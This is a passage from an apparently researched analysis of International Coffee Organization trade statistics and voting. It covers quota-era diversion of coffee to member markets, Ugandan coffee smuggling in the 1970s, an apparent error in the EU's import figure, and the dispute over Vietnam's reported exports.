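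Other court cases are harder to classify. In August 1984 customs officers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, seized 62 containers of coffee with an alleged value of $5 million, according to Ford (1985) in *Seaside Realty Corp. v. United States*. The coffee weighed 2,475,840 pounds, or about 18,700 bags. The government sought forfeiture under the same two statutes it had used against the alleged Chinese coffee, according to Gierbolini (1985) in *U.S. v. Approx. 2,475,840 Lbs. of Coffee Beans*. Those statutes cover smuggling and false statements to customs in general, so this seizure cannot be counted as quota fraud on that basis alone.

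### Tourist coffee and the second price

Traders used the term "tourist coffee" for coffee that left for a country outside the quota system and then turned up in a member country. Some used it more loosely for any coffee shipped with forged or stolen papers.

The trade began with the 33 "new markets" outside the quotas, which included Japan and paid less for coffee. Pieterse and Silvis cite earlier research that found Liberia, Morocco and Aruba among the apparently large exporters. Morocco and Aruba grow no coffee, so their presence in a table of exporters was clearly suspicious. Liberia's exports were harder to judge because it grew some coffee and part of them could have been genuine. The 1962 ban had a loophole for coffee that came through a non-member, which probably helped the trade.

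In 1971 Brazilian coffee cost an average of 25 cents a pound in Japan, including freight, and 41 cents in the United States, excluding freight. The figures for Ugandan coffee were 18 and 38 cents. These are average import values, so different grades of coffee could explain some of the gap, but probably not a difference of half.

The second price disappeared after the Council suspended quotas in December 1972, because exporters could sell freely to anyone. It returned when quotas resumed in 1980. By then farmers in several countries had planted more coffee in response to high prices in the late 1970s, and the new trees were starting to bear. Honduras expected a crop of about 1.5 million bags in 1982/83 and had a quota of 750,000. Costa Rica had about 2.07 million bags to export and a basic quota of 1.41 million. One Honduran exporter said the country had to sell to non-members "at almost any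 price".

Members' exports to non-members rose from 7.8 million bags in 1980/81 to 11.4 million in 1984/85, or from 13% to 16.5% of all their exports. Indonesia's rose from 366,000 bags to about 2.6 million. The average price non-members paid fell from late 1981 and by mid-1984 was half the price in member countries.

At $1.40 a pound, a buyer in a member country would have paid about $185,000 for 1,000 bags, and a buyer in a non-member country about half as much. A trader who could move the coffee from the non-member market to the member market had more than $90,000 to cover the extra freight, the false papers and the risk of seizure.

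Because the certificate for a non-member sale did not travel with the coffee, a trader diverting the parcel had to forge a certificate, obtain a genuine one issued for other coffee, or invent a new origin. The rules on non-member sales made diversion more expensive, but it remained profitable because the trader stood to gain half the price.

Pieterse and Silvis report that some estimates put the volume of tourist coffee at 3 million bags, but they don't explain how the figure was reached. It would mean that more than a quarter of the coffee sold to non-members in 1984/85 ended up in member countries. That is possible, since Comecon, the Soviet-led trading bloc, imported an estimated 4.3 million bags that year, leaving about 7 million for all other non-members. Working out how much of that was diverted would require knowing how much coffee those countries drank. American seizures, doubled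 to give an annual rate, come to about 6% of 3 million bags. Most of the coffee may have entered the United States undetected or gone to Europe, or the estimate may be much too high.

If the estimate is right, members bought about 5% more coffee from exporters than the vote base showed. The undercount probably fell mainly on a few exporters, because they made most of the sales to non-members. If every exporter had been undercounted by the same 5%, no country's votes would have changed.

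The decision to leave non-member sales out of the vote base had a larger and more certain effect. Indonesia had 45 votes in June 1986. It had been selling about 1.9 million bags a year to non-members, and if such sales had counted for every exporter, it would have had roughly 63 votes. This difference came from the definition of which exports counted and required no fraud. The 2007 formula counts exports to all destinations, so a false destination no longer affects an exporter's votes.

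Importing members objected to paying more than non-members for the same coffee. The United States estimated that the discounts were worth about $110 million a year to the Eastern bloc. In April 1985 the ICO targeted the profit from diversion rather than the paperwork. Its Resolution 336 required future sales to non-members to be at prices no lower than members paid for coffee of comparable quality.

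The price gap narrowed at first, then disappeared in February 1986, but only because the Council had suspended quotas again. The resolution's effect could therefore be observed for about ten months, and for part of that time a drought in Brazil was pushing up prices everywhere. The measured gap also depended on declared prices. An exporter could have invoiced a non-member at the official price and privately refunded part of it, which would have made the resolution look fully effective in the ICO's averages.

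Quotas returned in October 1987 and ended in July 1989. That month the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos issued a bulletin, quoted in Global Coffee Report's *Information central*, that listed the two-tier market among the agreement's failures. Rothfos complained that non-members were getting, at lower prices, high-quality coffee that buyers in member countries wanted and could not have. As a buyer, Rothfos had an obvious interest in free access, but its complaint suggests that the resolution had not closed the gap for long.

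### Ugandan coffee across the border

Ugandan coffee was smuggled in the 1970s, a practice known locally as *magendo*, because the state paid growers so little. Quotas had little to do with it, as they were not in force for most of the decade. In 1975/76 growers received 2.50 shillings a kilogram for coffee worth more than 13 shillings on the world market, while growers in Kenya, Rwanda and Zaire were getting around three times as much. Asiimwe (2012), in *From monopoly marketing to coffee magendo*, argues that the policies of Idi Amin's government worsened the existing failures of the state's coffee monopoly.

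A certificate of origin offered little protection against coffee being exported through a neighbouring country as that country's own. The exporting country's agency had to know where the coffee had grown, and it gained nothing by asking. Once Ugandan beans had been mixed with Kenyan ones, the seals, bag marks and shipping documents could all be in order.

There is plenty of evidence that coffee was smuggled from Uganda into Kenya in the 1970s. NZPA-Reuter's *Ugandan coffins full of beans* relayed a Radio Uganda report in April 1977 that smugglers were filling coffins with coffee and hiring professional mourners to go with them into Kenya. Others crossed Lake Victoria by boat. The government sent helicopters after them, and marines had just captured 24 people. Karimi's *‘Black gold’ trade that turned Kenyans into millionaires* describes hundreds of businessmen from Nairobi and Mombasa who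 went to the lakeside town of Kisumu in 1976 to buy the coffee. Musamali's *Flash back to 1970s coffee smuggling through Chepkube* describes a land route through border markets that, between 1975 and 1979, were the main outlets for Uganda's Arabica, the milder and usually more expensive of the two main coffee types.

These accounts agree on the routes and roughly on the years, but they are much weaker evidence of how much coffee was smuggled. Radio Uganda was the government's own station, and the government had successes to advertise. The other accounts were written later by journalists. The accounts also don't establish how the coffee was documented when it left Mombasa, the Kenyan port that also handled Uganda's legal exports. Kenya's export figures were too high only if Kenyan agencies certified the smuggled coffee as Kenyan, which seems likely but needs separate evidence.

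Uganda recorded an Arabica crop of 220,000 bags in 1982/83, out of 3.2 million bags of coffee, so the border markets that Musamali describes may have handled a couple of hundred thousand bags a year at most. The true number could be higher, because smuggling could have kept part of the crop out of the records. The boats on Lake Victoria could also have carried Robusta, which made up most of Uganda's coffee.

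Uganda's official crop and export totals are weak evidence that little coffee was smuggled. GAO's *Coffee Marketing* (1978), testimony from the US Congress's auditors, put the country's 1976/77 crop at 2.7 million bags and its 1976 exports at 2.6 million, which appears to leave hardly any coffee to smuggle. But Pieterse and Silvis explain that the ICO calculated each country's production from its official exports, domestic consumption and stocks, so unrecorded exports would have been missing from the crop estimate as well as the export total. If GAO's crop figure had a similar basis, the two totals would have agreed however much coffee was smuggled across the lake.

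Importers' statistics were not much more reliable. The United States recorded 941,000 bags from Uganda in 1976, but when officials could not determine where coffee had grown, they credited it to the country that had shipped it. GAO warned that the Ugandan figure could therefore be too high or too low. About 35% of the coffee from Uganda was consigned "to order", with no buyer named, compared with about 15% of all US coffee imports. This normal commercial practice does not prove fraud, but it would have made a suspicious shipment harder to trace.

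In 1975 Uganda set up an Economic Crimes Tribunal to punish smuggling, hoarding and overcharging, and many people were arrested in the following years. Donovan, in *Disciplining Citizens and Commodities*, finds that ordinary Ugandans often supported this kind of regulation. The tribunal does not seem to have stopped coffee smuggling, since the peak years Musamali gives for it begin in 1975. The number of arrests does not show how much coffee was smuggled, because a crackdown would raise arrests whether smuggling was growing or shrinking.

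Where coffee went depended more on price than on policing. In *Why we formed UCDA*, an account of the coffee authority Uganda created in 1991, Suruma recalls that the old marketing board paid growers less than 70% of the world price, and paid late. Coffee was then going to neighbouring countries, especially Rwanda, where buyers paid more and in cash. According to Fresh Cup's *A Short History of Coffee Label Fraud*, coffee has also moved in both directions between Uganda and Kenya, depending on which paid better.

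In the 1980s the quotas may have limited how much smuggling distorted the trade figures. A neighbour that received smuggled coffee could sell it to ICO members only if it had spare stamps. Otherwise it had to sell at a discount to non-members, and those sales earned no votes. In the 1970s there was no such limit. If smuggling had shifted 200,000 bags a year from Uganda's recorded exports to Kenya's for four years, Uganda would have lost about three votes and Kenya would have gained about three, at the 1986 rate.

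Ugandan coffee smuggled across the lake broke no quota at the time, but it could have helped Kenya get a larger one a few years later. When members divided up the quota in 1980, they started from each country's best production in either 1968–72 or 1976–78. Uganda could use the earlier period, before the smuggling peaked, and Kenya could use the later one, when its figures may have included Ugandan coffee. Negotiators then adjusted the results, so nobody can now trace particular bags into Kenya's quota.

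## Members' official returns and the coffee vote today

After quotas ended in July 1989, forging a certificate no longer got extra coffee into a closed market, and customs officers in importing countries had little use for certificates. The ICO kept them to count exports. In March 2011 its Council approved new rules for them under the heading of statistics, published in French as the International Coffee Organization's *Règlement sur les statistiques* (2011). These replaced earlier rules whose title had described a system of certificates of origin.

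Votes today are based on a table of trade figures rather than directly on certificates. Every summer the ICO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, send members this table, which shows each country's exports or imports over the past four calendar years. The figures become the vote base unless a member objects. They may draw on certificates, as well as customs statistics and whatever else a government has reported.

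### What the certificates still record

The ICO has revised the 2011 rules five times. Either customs or the certifying agency itself now validates each certificate. The agency sends the ICO in London a monthly list of shipments within 15 days and keeps its records for four years.

During the quota years, customs had to add its own seal to each certificate of origin. The seal had become optional by June 2020, when Colombia's coffee growers' federation noted the change in a proposal to the International Coffee Organization. The federation asked for electronic certificates and for the certifying agency's stamp to be enough to fix the date of export as well. Because the federation is itself Colombia's certifying agency, it was asking to confirm the departure of coffee it had certified, though both requests make sense for an office that processes a great many shipments.

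The certifying agencies differ a good deal. The International Coffee Organization's *List of exporting countries and their country codes, ICO Certifying Agents* (2026) names an exporters' council as one of the certifiers of Brazil's green coffee, while Indonesia's trade ministry works through 96 regional offices. Six of the 41 exporting countries have no agency listed. Five of them export very little, but the sixth, Peru, ships about 3.7 million bags a year and has 36 votes. Peru may have an agency that it has not reported to the ICO. Either way, the vote base records Peru's exports down to the individual bag, so the figure probably comes from customs or other national statistics.

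The list also has eight entries that read "Unregistered port", across India, Rwanda and Thailand. In February 2026 the ICO gave members nine days to check their entries, and later extended the deadline to the end of July. It will treat no reply as confirmation, so outdated entries can easily stay on the list.

It is harder to establish how closely exporters follow the rules. The International Coffee Organization's *Rule 3 of the Rules of Statistics* reminded them to mark their coffee after the Secretariat heard of a shipment in which neither the bags nor the container had an ICO mark. One case is little evidence of how common the problem is. But if nobody had certified that shipment, it would not have appeared on an agency's monthly list, and the Secretariat would have had to learn of it from someone else.

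### How the yearly table becomes final

The ICO sends out its table in July or August, and the Council settles the votes at the start of the coffee year in October. Members had 17 days to respond in 2020, 20 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. A figure stands if the member it concerns raises no objection.

In 2020 the International Coffee Organization (ICO) said its tables were based on information received from members up to the day before. It asked for "any corrections" and set no conditions. By August 2024 it was describing the figures as "based on official data available at the ICO", and a member that wanted a change had to name an official source. The English circular of July 2025 has the same requirement but doesn't describe the data. The French version, *Base de calcul de la répartition initiale des voix* (2025), still has the 2024 phrase, so it was probably left out of the English by accident.

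The change between 2020 and 2024 looks more important. Under the older wording, a country's figure was the one its government submitted. Under the newer wording, it could also be an official statistic that the Secretariat found itself, and a government that disagreed would have to point to another official record. This makes it harder to invent a figure for the purpose, but it protects much less against a government whose published statistics are wrong, since the official source for a country's exports will usually be one of its own government offices.

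A member can challenge its own figure, as Vietnam has done, but it is less clear whether it can challenge a rival's. Exporters have a reason to check one another's figures because they compete for a fixed number of votes, but the wording about the members "concerned" seems to let only the country whose trade is in question object. Even if a rival could object, it would need an official source for the other country's exports, most obviously the import statistics of the countries that bought the coffee.

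### Which figures change

The tables of August 2024 and July 2025 both cover 2021 to 2023, so a comparison shows which past figures the ICO changed in between. Of 147 figures, eight are different:

| Member | Year | August 2024 table (bags) | July 2025 table (bags) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2023 | 39,030,635 | 39,704,532 | +673,897 |
| Ethiopia | 2023 | 3,369,081 | 3,569,081 | +200,000 |
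| Cameroon | 2023 | 119,200 | 224,319 | +105,119 |
| Cuba | 2021 | 21,583 | 24,641 | +3,058 |
| Cuba | 2022 | 16,200 | 16,627 | +427 |
| Russia | 2023 | 5,397,992 | 5,850,992 | +453,000 |
| Tunisia | 2022 | 493,094 | 536,315 | +43,221 |
| Tunisia | 2023 | 156,959 | 219,056 | +62,097 |

All eight changes are upward. Late returns could explain this, because a missing month makes a total too low. Governments may also write to London only when a correction helps them, though Cuba could hardly have gained a vote from a few thousand bags. Ethiopia's two figures differ by a single digit, which suggests a typing error.

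The effect on votes is small and rather arbitrary. In the March 2026 distribution, ordinary rounding left exporters two votes short of 1,000, and the International Coffee Organization (ICO) gave the spare votes to Cameroon and Costa Rica, whose unrounded votes were closest to the next whole number. If the exporters' figures had stayed as they were in 2024, the same rounding method would have given Ethiopia and Cameroon one vote fewer each, and Indonesia and Vietnam one more each. Brazil's correction was the largest in bags, but Brazil would still have had 358 votes without any of the changes.

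Corrections do not seem to change earlier vote tables. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2024/25* (October 2025) still relied on the August 2024 table, although the ICO had circulated better figures for 2023 in July. A member that misses the deadline can therefore lose a vote for a year even if the ICO later accepts its figure.

Some of the remaining figures are probably estimates. Cameroon's old figure for 2023 and Cuba's for 2022 both ended in two zeros, and more exact numbers have replaced them. In the July 2025 table, 38 exporters have nonzero figures for 2024, and eight of those figures end in two zeros. If all 38 were sums of individual shipments, on average fewer than one would end that way by chance. Most of the eight countries are small, but Mexico, Nicaragua and Ethiopia are among them.

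Ethiopia's figure for 2024 is 6,340,000 bags, up from 3,569,081 the year before. The rise may well be real, but the 2024 figure is a very round number, and Ethiopia would have about six fewer votes if it had only repeated its 2023 exports.

### The European Union's extra 23 million bags

The largest error in the current vote figures is in the EU's average imports, but it doesn't change any member's votes. The International Coffee Organization put those imports at 81.2 million bags in July 2025, but the vote documents of October 2025 and March 2026 list them as 104.3 million.

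One possible reason is that the ICO had begun to count coffee that EU countries sell to one another. In 2020 it was using consolidated figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which presumably left that trade out, and the 2022 agreement would bring it in. But the numbers point to a simpler explanation:

| Average imports, 2021–2024 | Bags |
|---|---|
| EU in the July 2025 table | 81,214,653 |
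| The six other importing members in the October 2025 document | 23,075,111 |
| Sum of these two figures | 104,289,764 |
| EU in the October 2025 document | 104,289,764 |

The EU's new figure equals its old one plus the imports of Japan, Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Tunisia and the United Kingdom, to the last bag. Someone seems to have put the total for all importing members in the EU's row. Trade between EU countries is very unlikely to have matched those six countries' imports exactly.

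The mistake also inflated the importers' total to 127.4 million bags by counting the other six members twice. The correct total is 104.3 million, slightly less than the 105.2 million that exporting members shipped. The mistake therefore accounts for the apparent surplus of imports in the March 2026 table, and neither re-exports nor coffee grown outside the ICO is needed to explain it.

By mid-September 2025 the International Coffee Organization was already calculating votes from a revised version of the July table. Japan's average also fell by about 14,000 bags between July and October, so there was at least one ordinary correction. Someone could have made the slip while revising the table or while copying its figures into the vote document.

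The formula alone would give the EU about 756 votes on the July figure and 795 on the October one, but the two-thirds limit caps it at 666 in both cases.

After receiving their basic votes, the other six members divide the remaining 304 in proportion to their imports. Japan accounts for 7.1 million of their 23.1 million bags, so it receives 94 of these votes, for a total of 99. The EU's imports do not enter into that calculation. Since contributions follow votes, the mistake did not change any member's contribution either.

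This may be why the figure lasted. The International Coffee Organization submitted it to the Council for approval in October, and it was unchanged in March. If the same 23 million bags had been added to Brazil's row, Brazil would have had about 450 votes instead of 358, and other exporters would surely have noticed. The lack of a challenge is evidence that a figure is accurate only if an error in it would have harmed some member.

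### What the 2022 agreement would count

Under the 2022 agreement, the same error would cost the EU money, because contributions would depend on trade with no upper limit. EU officials would therefore have a good reason to check the table closely. Half of the ICO's current budget of about £2.4 million would be divided in proportion to trade volume. If only exporters' exports and importers' imports counted, 23 million extra bags would raise the EU's share of that volume from about 39% to 45%, and its contribution by roughly £70,000 a year.

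They would also have more to check. The International Coffee Organization's new text counts the EU's exports and imports "within itself" towards both votes and contributions. Suppose the 1,000 bags of Honduran coffee clear customs at Antwerp and a Belgian trader sells them to a roaster in Milan. They would count as an EU import from Honduras, a Belgian export and an Italian import. Contributions depend on imports and exports together, so the 1,000 bags would add 3,000 to the EU's total trade. The sale to Milan crosses no customs frontier, so the evidence for it has to come from businesses' returns instead of customs declarations.

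Delgado reported in *ICO's Executive Director Outlines New System, Contributions, Markets* that the ICO's executive director, Vanusia Nogueira, expected importing countries to pay 53% of contributions instead of half. Nogueira described the new system as proportional to physical volume and did not mention the half that depends on value. The 53% is only a rough guide, because in February 2026 a working group preparing for the agreement still had to settle the method of calculation. The group also had to consider transitional arrangements for some exporting and developing countries whose payments would rise.

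Counting export value as well as volume would move votes toward countries with expensive coffee. An exporter with 1% of the volume and twice the average price has about 2% of the value, so its share of the proportional votes would rise from 1% to 1.5% if the two were weighted equally. A government or trader could then shift votes by misstating prices, even if it reported volumes accurately.

Processed coffee adds another difficulty. The new agreement calls for a conversion factor for premixed coffee, which is instant or ground coffee combined with sugar or creamer. Customs records do not always show how much coffee a mixture contains, or give a precise enough HS code, the number that identifies a product in the classification system customs services share. According to the International Coffee Organization's *ICO conversion factors* (2026), these products are on average 10% to 40% coffee,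 and the Secretariat has been treating doubtful cases as instant coffee.

That practice could exaggerate some countries' exports. A tonne of mix that is one-fifth coffee represents 0.52 tonnes of green coffee at the current factor of 2.6. If the Secretariat treats the whole tonne as instant coffee, it counts 2.6 tonnes, five times the correct amount. The overall effect is probably modest, since instant coffee of all kinds made up only about an eighth of producing countries' exports in 2025, but it would be concentrated in the few countries that make a lot of the mix.

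In May 2026 the Secretariat responded to members' questions about the effect on their contributions. It reported that changing the conversion factors for instant and premixed coffee by up to 20% would change no member's vote count by more than three, or about £3,650 at current rates. Raising the factor for roasted coffee by up to 6% would change no member's count by more than one. These simulations used the 2007 formula, so they only partly show the effect under the new agreement, where a conversion factor would affect the half of a member's contribution based on volume but not the half based on value.

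The instant coffee factor could well change. The International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026) records that Papua New Guinea's delegate suggested at the February meeting that better technology had made the factor obsolete. If factories now get more instant coffee out of each bean, the factor should be lower, and recorded exports would probably fall the most for Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

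The new agreement would leave the certificates much as they are. Exporting members would be responsible for issuing them properly, but a member with a good reason could ask the Council to let it send the data another way. Importing members would have to supply regular figures on re-exports.

The penalties for poor reporting are mild. If a member sends no statistics for two years and neither explains why nor asks for help, the Council "may take initiatives" to obtain them. A member that fails to pay its contribution loses its votes after six months, so a government short of money and staff would have more reason to pay than to improve its export figures.

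### Whether the new agreement is in force

In July 2026 the ICO was still working under the 2007 agreement. By 24 March, eight exporting members and three importing members had completed the procedures for joining the new agreement, and the three importers held 16.7% of importing members' votes (International Coffee Organization, 2026). The Council's decisions that month list a lower importer share of 15.2%, which matches the combined share of Japan and Switzerland without Norway.

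The EU has 66.6% of the importers' votes in this count and had not yet signed, so the agreement could not reach the two-thirds threshold without it. In February the EU's delegate expected ratification by the end of 2026 and thought the agreement might take effect around then or in early 2027. Exporters could still delay it, because Brazil had signed but not ratified, and all the other exporters that had signed or ratified had only 55.5% of the exporters' votes. The countries that have ratified could also agree to bring the treaty into force among themselves, although an ICO without Brazil or the EU would cover little of the coffee trade.

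Old trade figures affect this process too, because the treaty fixed the votes for ratification at their 6 June 2022 levels. Vietnam's approval in March 2026 therefore counted for 15.3% of exporters' votes, though Vietnam has 8.9% in the October 2025 table, which uses exports from 2021 to 2024.

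## The dispute over Vietnam's coffee exports

Vietnam, the world's largest producer of Robusta, has a smaller share of the exporters' votes than before because the ICO now uses a much lower figure for its exports. Vietnam's average annual exports were 28.4 million bags in the vote base of July 2020 and 11.1 million in that of July 2025. The decline stems from a 2021 disagreement over an unpaid contribution, when Vietnam's coffee association argued that the ICO had overstated the country's exports.

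### A request for fewer votes

For 2020/21, the Secretariat calculated Vietnam's votes from average exports of 28,399,669 bags in 2016–2019. This gave Vietnam 202 votes and a contribution of £190,284. The Vietnam Coffee-Cocoa Association (VICOFA) put the average at 24,421,958 bags, which would have given Vietnam 180 votes and a contribution of about £169,400. VICOFA's letters are attached to the International Coffee Organization's *Restoration of Voting Rights of Viet Nam* (2021), a draft resolution for the Council.

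VICOFA wanted the government to have fewer votes because VICOFA had to pay Vietnam's contribution. It does so on behalf of the agriculture ministry, using a fee on coffee exports, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Payment of arrears in contributions to the Administrative Budget* (2023). In 2021 it had already told exporters what they owed for the previous year and felt unable to ask them for more.

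The objection came after the International Coffee Organization's deadline for corrections, 14 August 2020, and after the Council approved the figures that September. The earliest letter VICOFA cites is from June 2021.

VICOFA had a point, because the Secretariat had changed its source. VICOFA took its figures from certificates of origin issued by the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the country's certifying agency. The ICO's 2019 table listed Vietnam's exports for 2016, 2017 and 2018 as 27.6, 22.4 and 28.0 million bags, all within about 2% of the chamber's figures. A year later, the ICO listed 29.7, 25.1 and 31.4 million bags for the same years.

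The 2016 figure in the ICO's 2019 table can be derived exactly from the chamber's certificates. These covered 1,634,461,158 kilograms, or 27,241,019 bags. Converting the roasted and instant coffee in that total to its green equivalent adds about 327,000 bags, which gives the table's figure of 27,568,142. The Secretariat was therefore using certificates in 2019 and something else in 2020, probably Vietnamese customs statistics. VICOFA admitted that the chamber's data had reached London late because of a software upgrade, which would have given the Secretariat a reason to use another source.

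The match also shows that VICOFA divided the total weight by 60 without converting the processed coffee. The correct method would have added about 590,000 bags to its figure for 2019 and about two votes to the 180 it asked for.

### Lao and Chinese coffee in transit

VICOFA attributed the gap to coffee from Laos and China that passes through Vietnam every year as "temporary imports and re-exports". The chamber does not certify this coffee as Vietnamese, but customs counts it when it leaves. If VICOFA's explanation is correct, it was right to exclude this coffee, since the ICO credits coffee to the country where it grew.

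The two sets of figures, in millions of bags, were:

| Year | ICO table of July 2020 | Certificates | Gap | Certificates as share of ICO figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 2017 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 87% |
| 2018 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 3.6 | 89% |
| 2019 | 27.4 | 20.7 | 6.7 | 75% |

Transit through Vietnam cannot explain the whole 2019 gap of 6.7 million bags. China grows roughly two million bags a year and Laos well under a million, and both countries consume some of their coffee or export it by other routes. Even if every bag had left through Vietnam, transit would account for less than half of the gap. It could account for most of the gap in earlier years, but only if nearly all of both crops passed through Vietnam.

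The 2020 figures are even harder to explain than the previous year's. The International Coffee Organization first put Vietnam's exports at 25.35 million bags, close to the 25.2 million that Vietnam's statistics office expected near the end of that year, according to the Italian coffee news site Comunicaffe. The ICO later cut its figure to 12.5 million. If coffee in transit made up the difference, China and Laos would have sent 12.8 million bags through Vietnam in 2020, more than Colombia exported.

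VICOFA itself had used the larger totals in public. According to VietNamNet's *Difficulties still ahead for coffee sector insiders*, its vice-chairman told a meeting in January 2021 that Vietnam had shipped 1.61 million tonnes, or about 26.8 million bags, in the 2019/20 crop year. His total included 110,000 tonnes of roasted and instant coffee, but the chamber's certificates for 2019 covered only about 37,000 tonnes of these products. Sugar and creamer in premixed coffee might explain part of the difference, as might the slightly different periods. Lao beans in transit would not explain it, because they were raw and the difference is in processed coffee.

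### Coffee exported without certificates

A more likely explanation is that much of Vietnam's own coffee left without a certificate, or with one that never reached the chamber's database. The monthly data attached to VICOFA's letter support this. Certified exports were 7% lower in January to May 2019 than in the same months of 2018, but 39% lower in October to December. The drop began in July, and by September the certificates covered only 55,000 tonnes, compared with 125,000 in June. VICOFA's vice-chairman reported that actual exports fell only 5% between the 2018/19 and 2019/20 crop years.

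The chamber had already lost its data for June to September 2018 in a software upgrade, and it filled the gap with the help of the customs office. The figures for those four months are in whole tonnes and do not separate green coffee from roasted or instant, so they are probably customs totals. If so, VICOFA's certificate figure for 2018 included four months of the customs data that VICOFA was objecting to, along with any coffee in transit counted in those data.

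Without the four months of apparent customs data, certificates covered about 84% of the ICO's export figure in 2018, rather than the 89% shown in the table. The share then fell every year, from 92% in 2016 to 87% in 2017, 84% in 2018 and 75% in 2019. If the ICO's revised figure for 2020 also came from certificates, the share fell to about half that year.

It is less clear why exporters would have stopped getting certificates. They may have had little use for them, since customs officers abroad seldom needed to see one. Exporters could also have saved money by going without if VICOFA charged its fee by certified volume. But Vietnam's contribution comes to less than a penny a bag, so avoiding paperwork seems a more plausible motive. The monthly totals would look the same if the chamber's records had lapsed again, so they cannot show whether exporters stopped getting certificates at all.

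### How the lower figure entered the vote base

The ICO's published vote tables show when the figure changed but not why. In July 2021 the vote base for 2021/22 still had the higher figures for Vietnam, which averaged 27.3 million bags for 2017–2020. On 1 September, the day of VICOFA's main letter, the International Coffee Organization's *Initial distribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2021/22* (2021) gave Vietnam 181 votes, based on that average, and Brazil 249. The Council met on 9 and 10 September.

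The International Coffee Organization then put a second revision of the vote base on the agenda for the finance committee's meeting on 30 September. Vietnam's average had fallen to 20.9 million bags. The organization's *Initial distribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2021/22* (2022), a corrected copy of the resulting distribution, gives Vietnam 147 votes and Brazil 263.

In June 2022, the International Coffee Organization updated the distribution "approved in September 2021" only for changes in membership. It still used the average of 20.9 million, so the approved version probably used that figure too.

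The revision went further than VICOFA's letter, which covered only 2016–2019. If the Secretariat used VICOFA's figures for 2017, 2018 and 2019, the new average implies about 13.3 million bags for 2020, down from 25.35 million. The Secretariat must therefore have changed its source for Vietnam rather than just correcting the disputed years.

In the International Coffee Organization's table of July 2022, the 2018 figure is identical to VICOFA's, with no conversion of processed coffee. The 2019 figure is 20.5 million bags, slightly below VICOFA's.

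The change also affected the new coffee agreement, whose entry into force depends on the votes each member had on 6 June 2022. Vietnam had 153 on that date. The average of 27.3 million bags would have given it 188, so its approval in 2026 would have counted for 18.8% instead of 15.3%.

### The debt and Resolution 475

Vietnam had no votes during the dispute because it was in arrears. The International Coffee Organization's *Re-distribution of votes in the Council* (2021) lists it among the members in arrears on 7 September. At the end of November, Vietnam still owed the full £190,284.

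VICOFA proposed to pay the lower amount if the ICO waived the remaining £20,980. It argued that the sum meant little to the ICO but a lot to exporters facing the pandemic and low coffee prices. It also mentioned that it was consulting exporters on whether to support an extension of the 2007 agreement, which would bring the ICO two more years of Vietnam's "big contribution". Vietnam was due to pay about a fifth of the exporting members' half of the budget, so the ICO had a strong reason to keep it as a member. The November draft resolution included the waiver.

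By 24 January 2022, Vietnam had paid £90,284 and owed £100,000. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2021/22* (2022), issued on 2 February, still gave Vietnam no votes and raised Brazil's total to 397. That table used the old averages for 2016–2019, although its introduction referred to the revised distribution of September. With the revised averages, Brazil would have had 411 votes.

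On 9 February the Council approved Resolution 475, published as the International Coffee Organization's *Restoration of Voting Rights of Viet Nam* (2022). It restored Vietnam's votes immediately, on condition that Vietnam paid the remaining £100,000 by the end of June and its contribution for 2021/22 by the end of December. The resolution no longer included the waiver, and the £100,000 was the balance of the original bill, so Vietnam paid for 2020/21 based on the figures it had disputed.

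The resolution settled the debt without mentioning export figures or deciding which data were right. The Secretariat had in effect already accepted VICOFA's source for later years, and this was worth more to Vietnam than the waiver. The resolution put Vietnam's contribution for 2021/22 at £153,433, which is 161 votes at £953 each. Under the distribution of 1 September, which also left out members with long-standing arrears, Vietnam would have had 198 votes and owed £188,694, so the new data saved it £35,261 that year.

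### Vietnam's exports in later tables

As each new year entered the average and an older one dropped out, Vietnam's figure continued to fall:

| Vote base | Years averaged | Vietnam's average (million bags) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 2016–2019 | 28.4 |
| July 2021 | 2017–2020 | 27.3 |
| September 2021, revised | 2017–2020 | 20.9 |
| July 2022 | 2018–2021 | 18.1 |
| September 2023 | 2019–2022 | 15.4 |
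| August 2024 | 2020–2023 | 12.2 |
| July 2025 | 2021–2024 | 11.1 |

The annual figures behind the latest average are 11.7 million bags for 2021, 16.9 million for 2022, 7.8 million for 2023 and 8.1 million for 2024. They are far too low to be Vietnam's total exports. According to *Coffee Exports by Country*, a page by the Vietnamese company Helena Coffee, customs recorded 549,900 tonnes, or 9.2 million bags, in the first five months of 2021. That is more than three quarters of the ICO's figure for the whole year. The brokerage StoneX reported an estimate of 12.13 million bags of green coffee for the six months from October 2021, more than the ICO recorded for all of 2021.

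The size of the crop also suggests that Vietnam exported more than 7.8 million bags in 2023. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) expected the country to produce 30.93 million bags in 2022/23, as reported in Comunicaffe's *Vietnam*. An earlier USDA forecast, also reported by Comunicaffe, put domestic consumption at 3.2 million bags in 2020/21. If Vietnam had exported only 7.8 million bags, nearly 20 million would have been left over from a single crop, or about half of what Brazil exports in a year. Stocks that large would have been hard to miss. Importing countries' records offer a further check, independent of Vietnamese sources.

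### Recalculating the 2025/26 votes

In the March 2026 distribution, Vietnam has 97 votes and Brazil 358. USDA's estimates give a rough idea of how these would change if the vote base included all of Vietnam's exports. It put them at 27 million bags for 2021/22 and forecast 26.65 million for 2022/23. USDA may well have relied on Vietnamese customs data, so its figures do not confirm that data independently, and they do not cover the whole of 2021–2024. Taking their average, 26.8 million bags, as Vietnam's four-year average gives these votes:

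| Member | March 2026 distribution | With 26.8 million bags for Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 97 | 198 |
| Brazil | 358 | 312 |
| Colombia | 103 | 90 |

With less than a third of the votes, Brazil could still block an ordinary decision alone, but it would need help to defeat an amendment to the agreement. The low figure for Vietnam therefore gives Brazil the power to defeat an amendment alone.

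Brazil would fall below a third of the votes if Vietnam's average exports were anywhere above about 19 million bags, so this result does not depend on an exact figure for Vietnam. If exports in 2021 and 2022 were near USDA's estimates, the average could be below 19 million only if Vietnam exported about 11 million bags a year or less in 2023 and 2024. That is very unlikely for a country with a crop of around 30 million bags.

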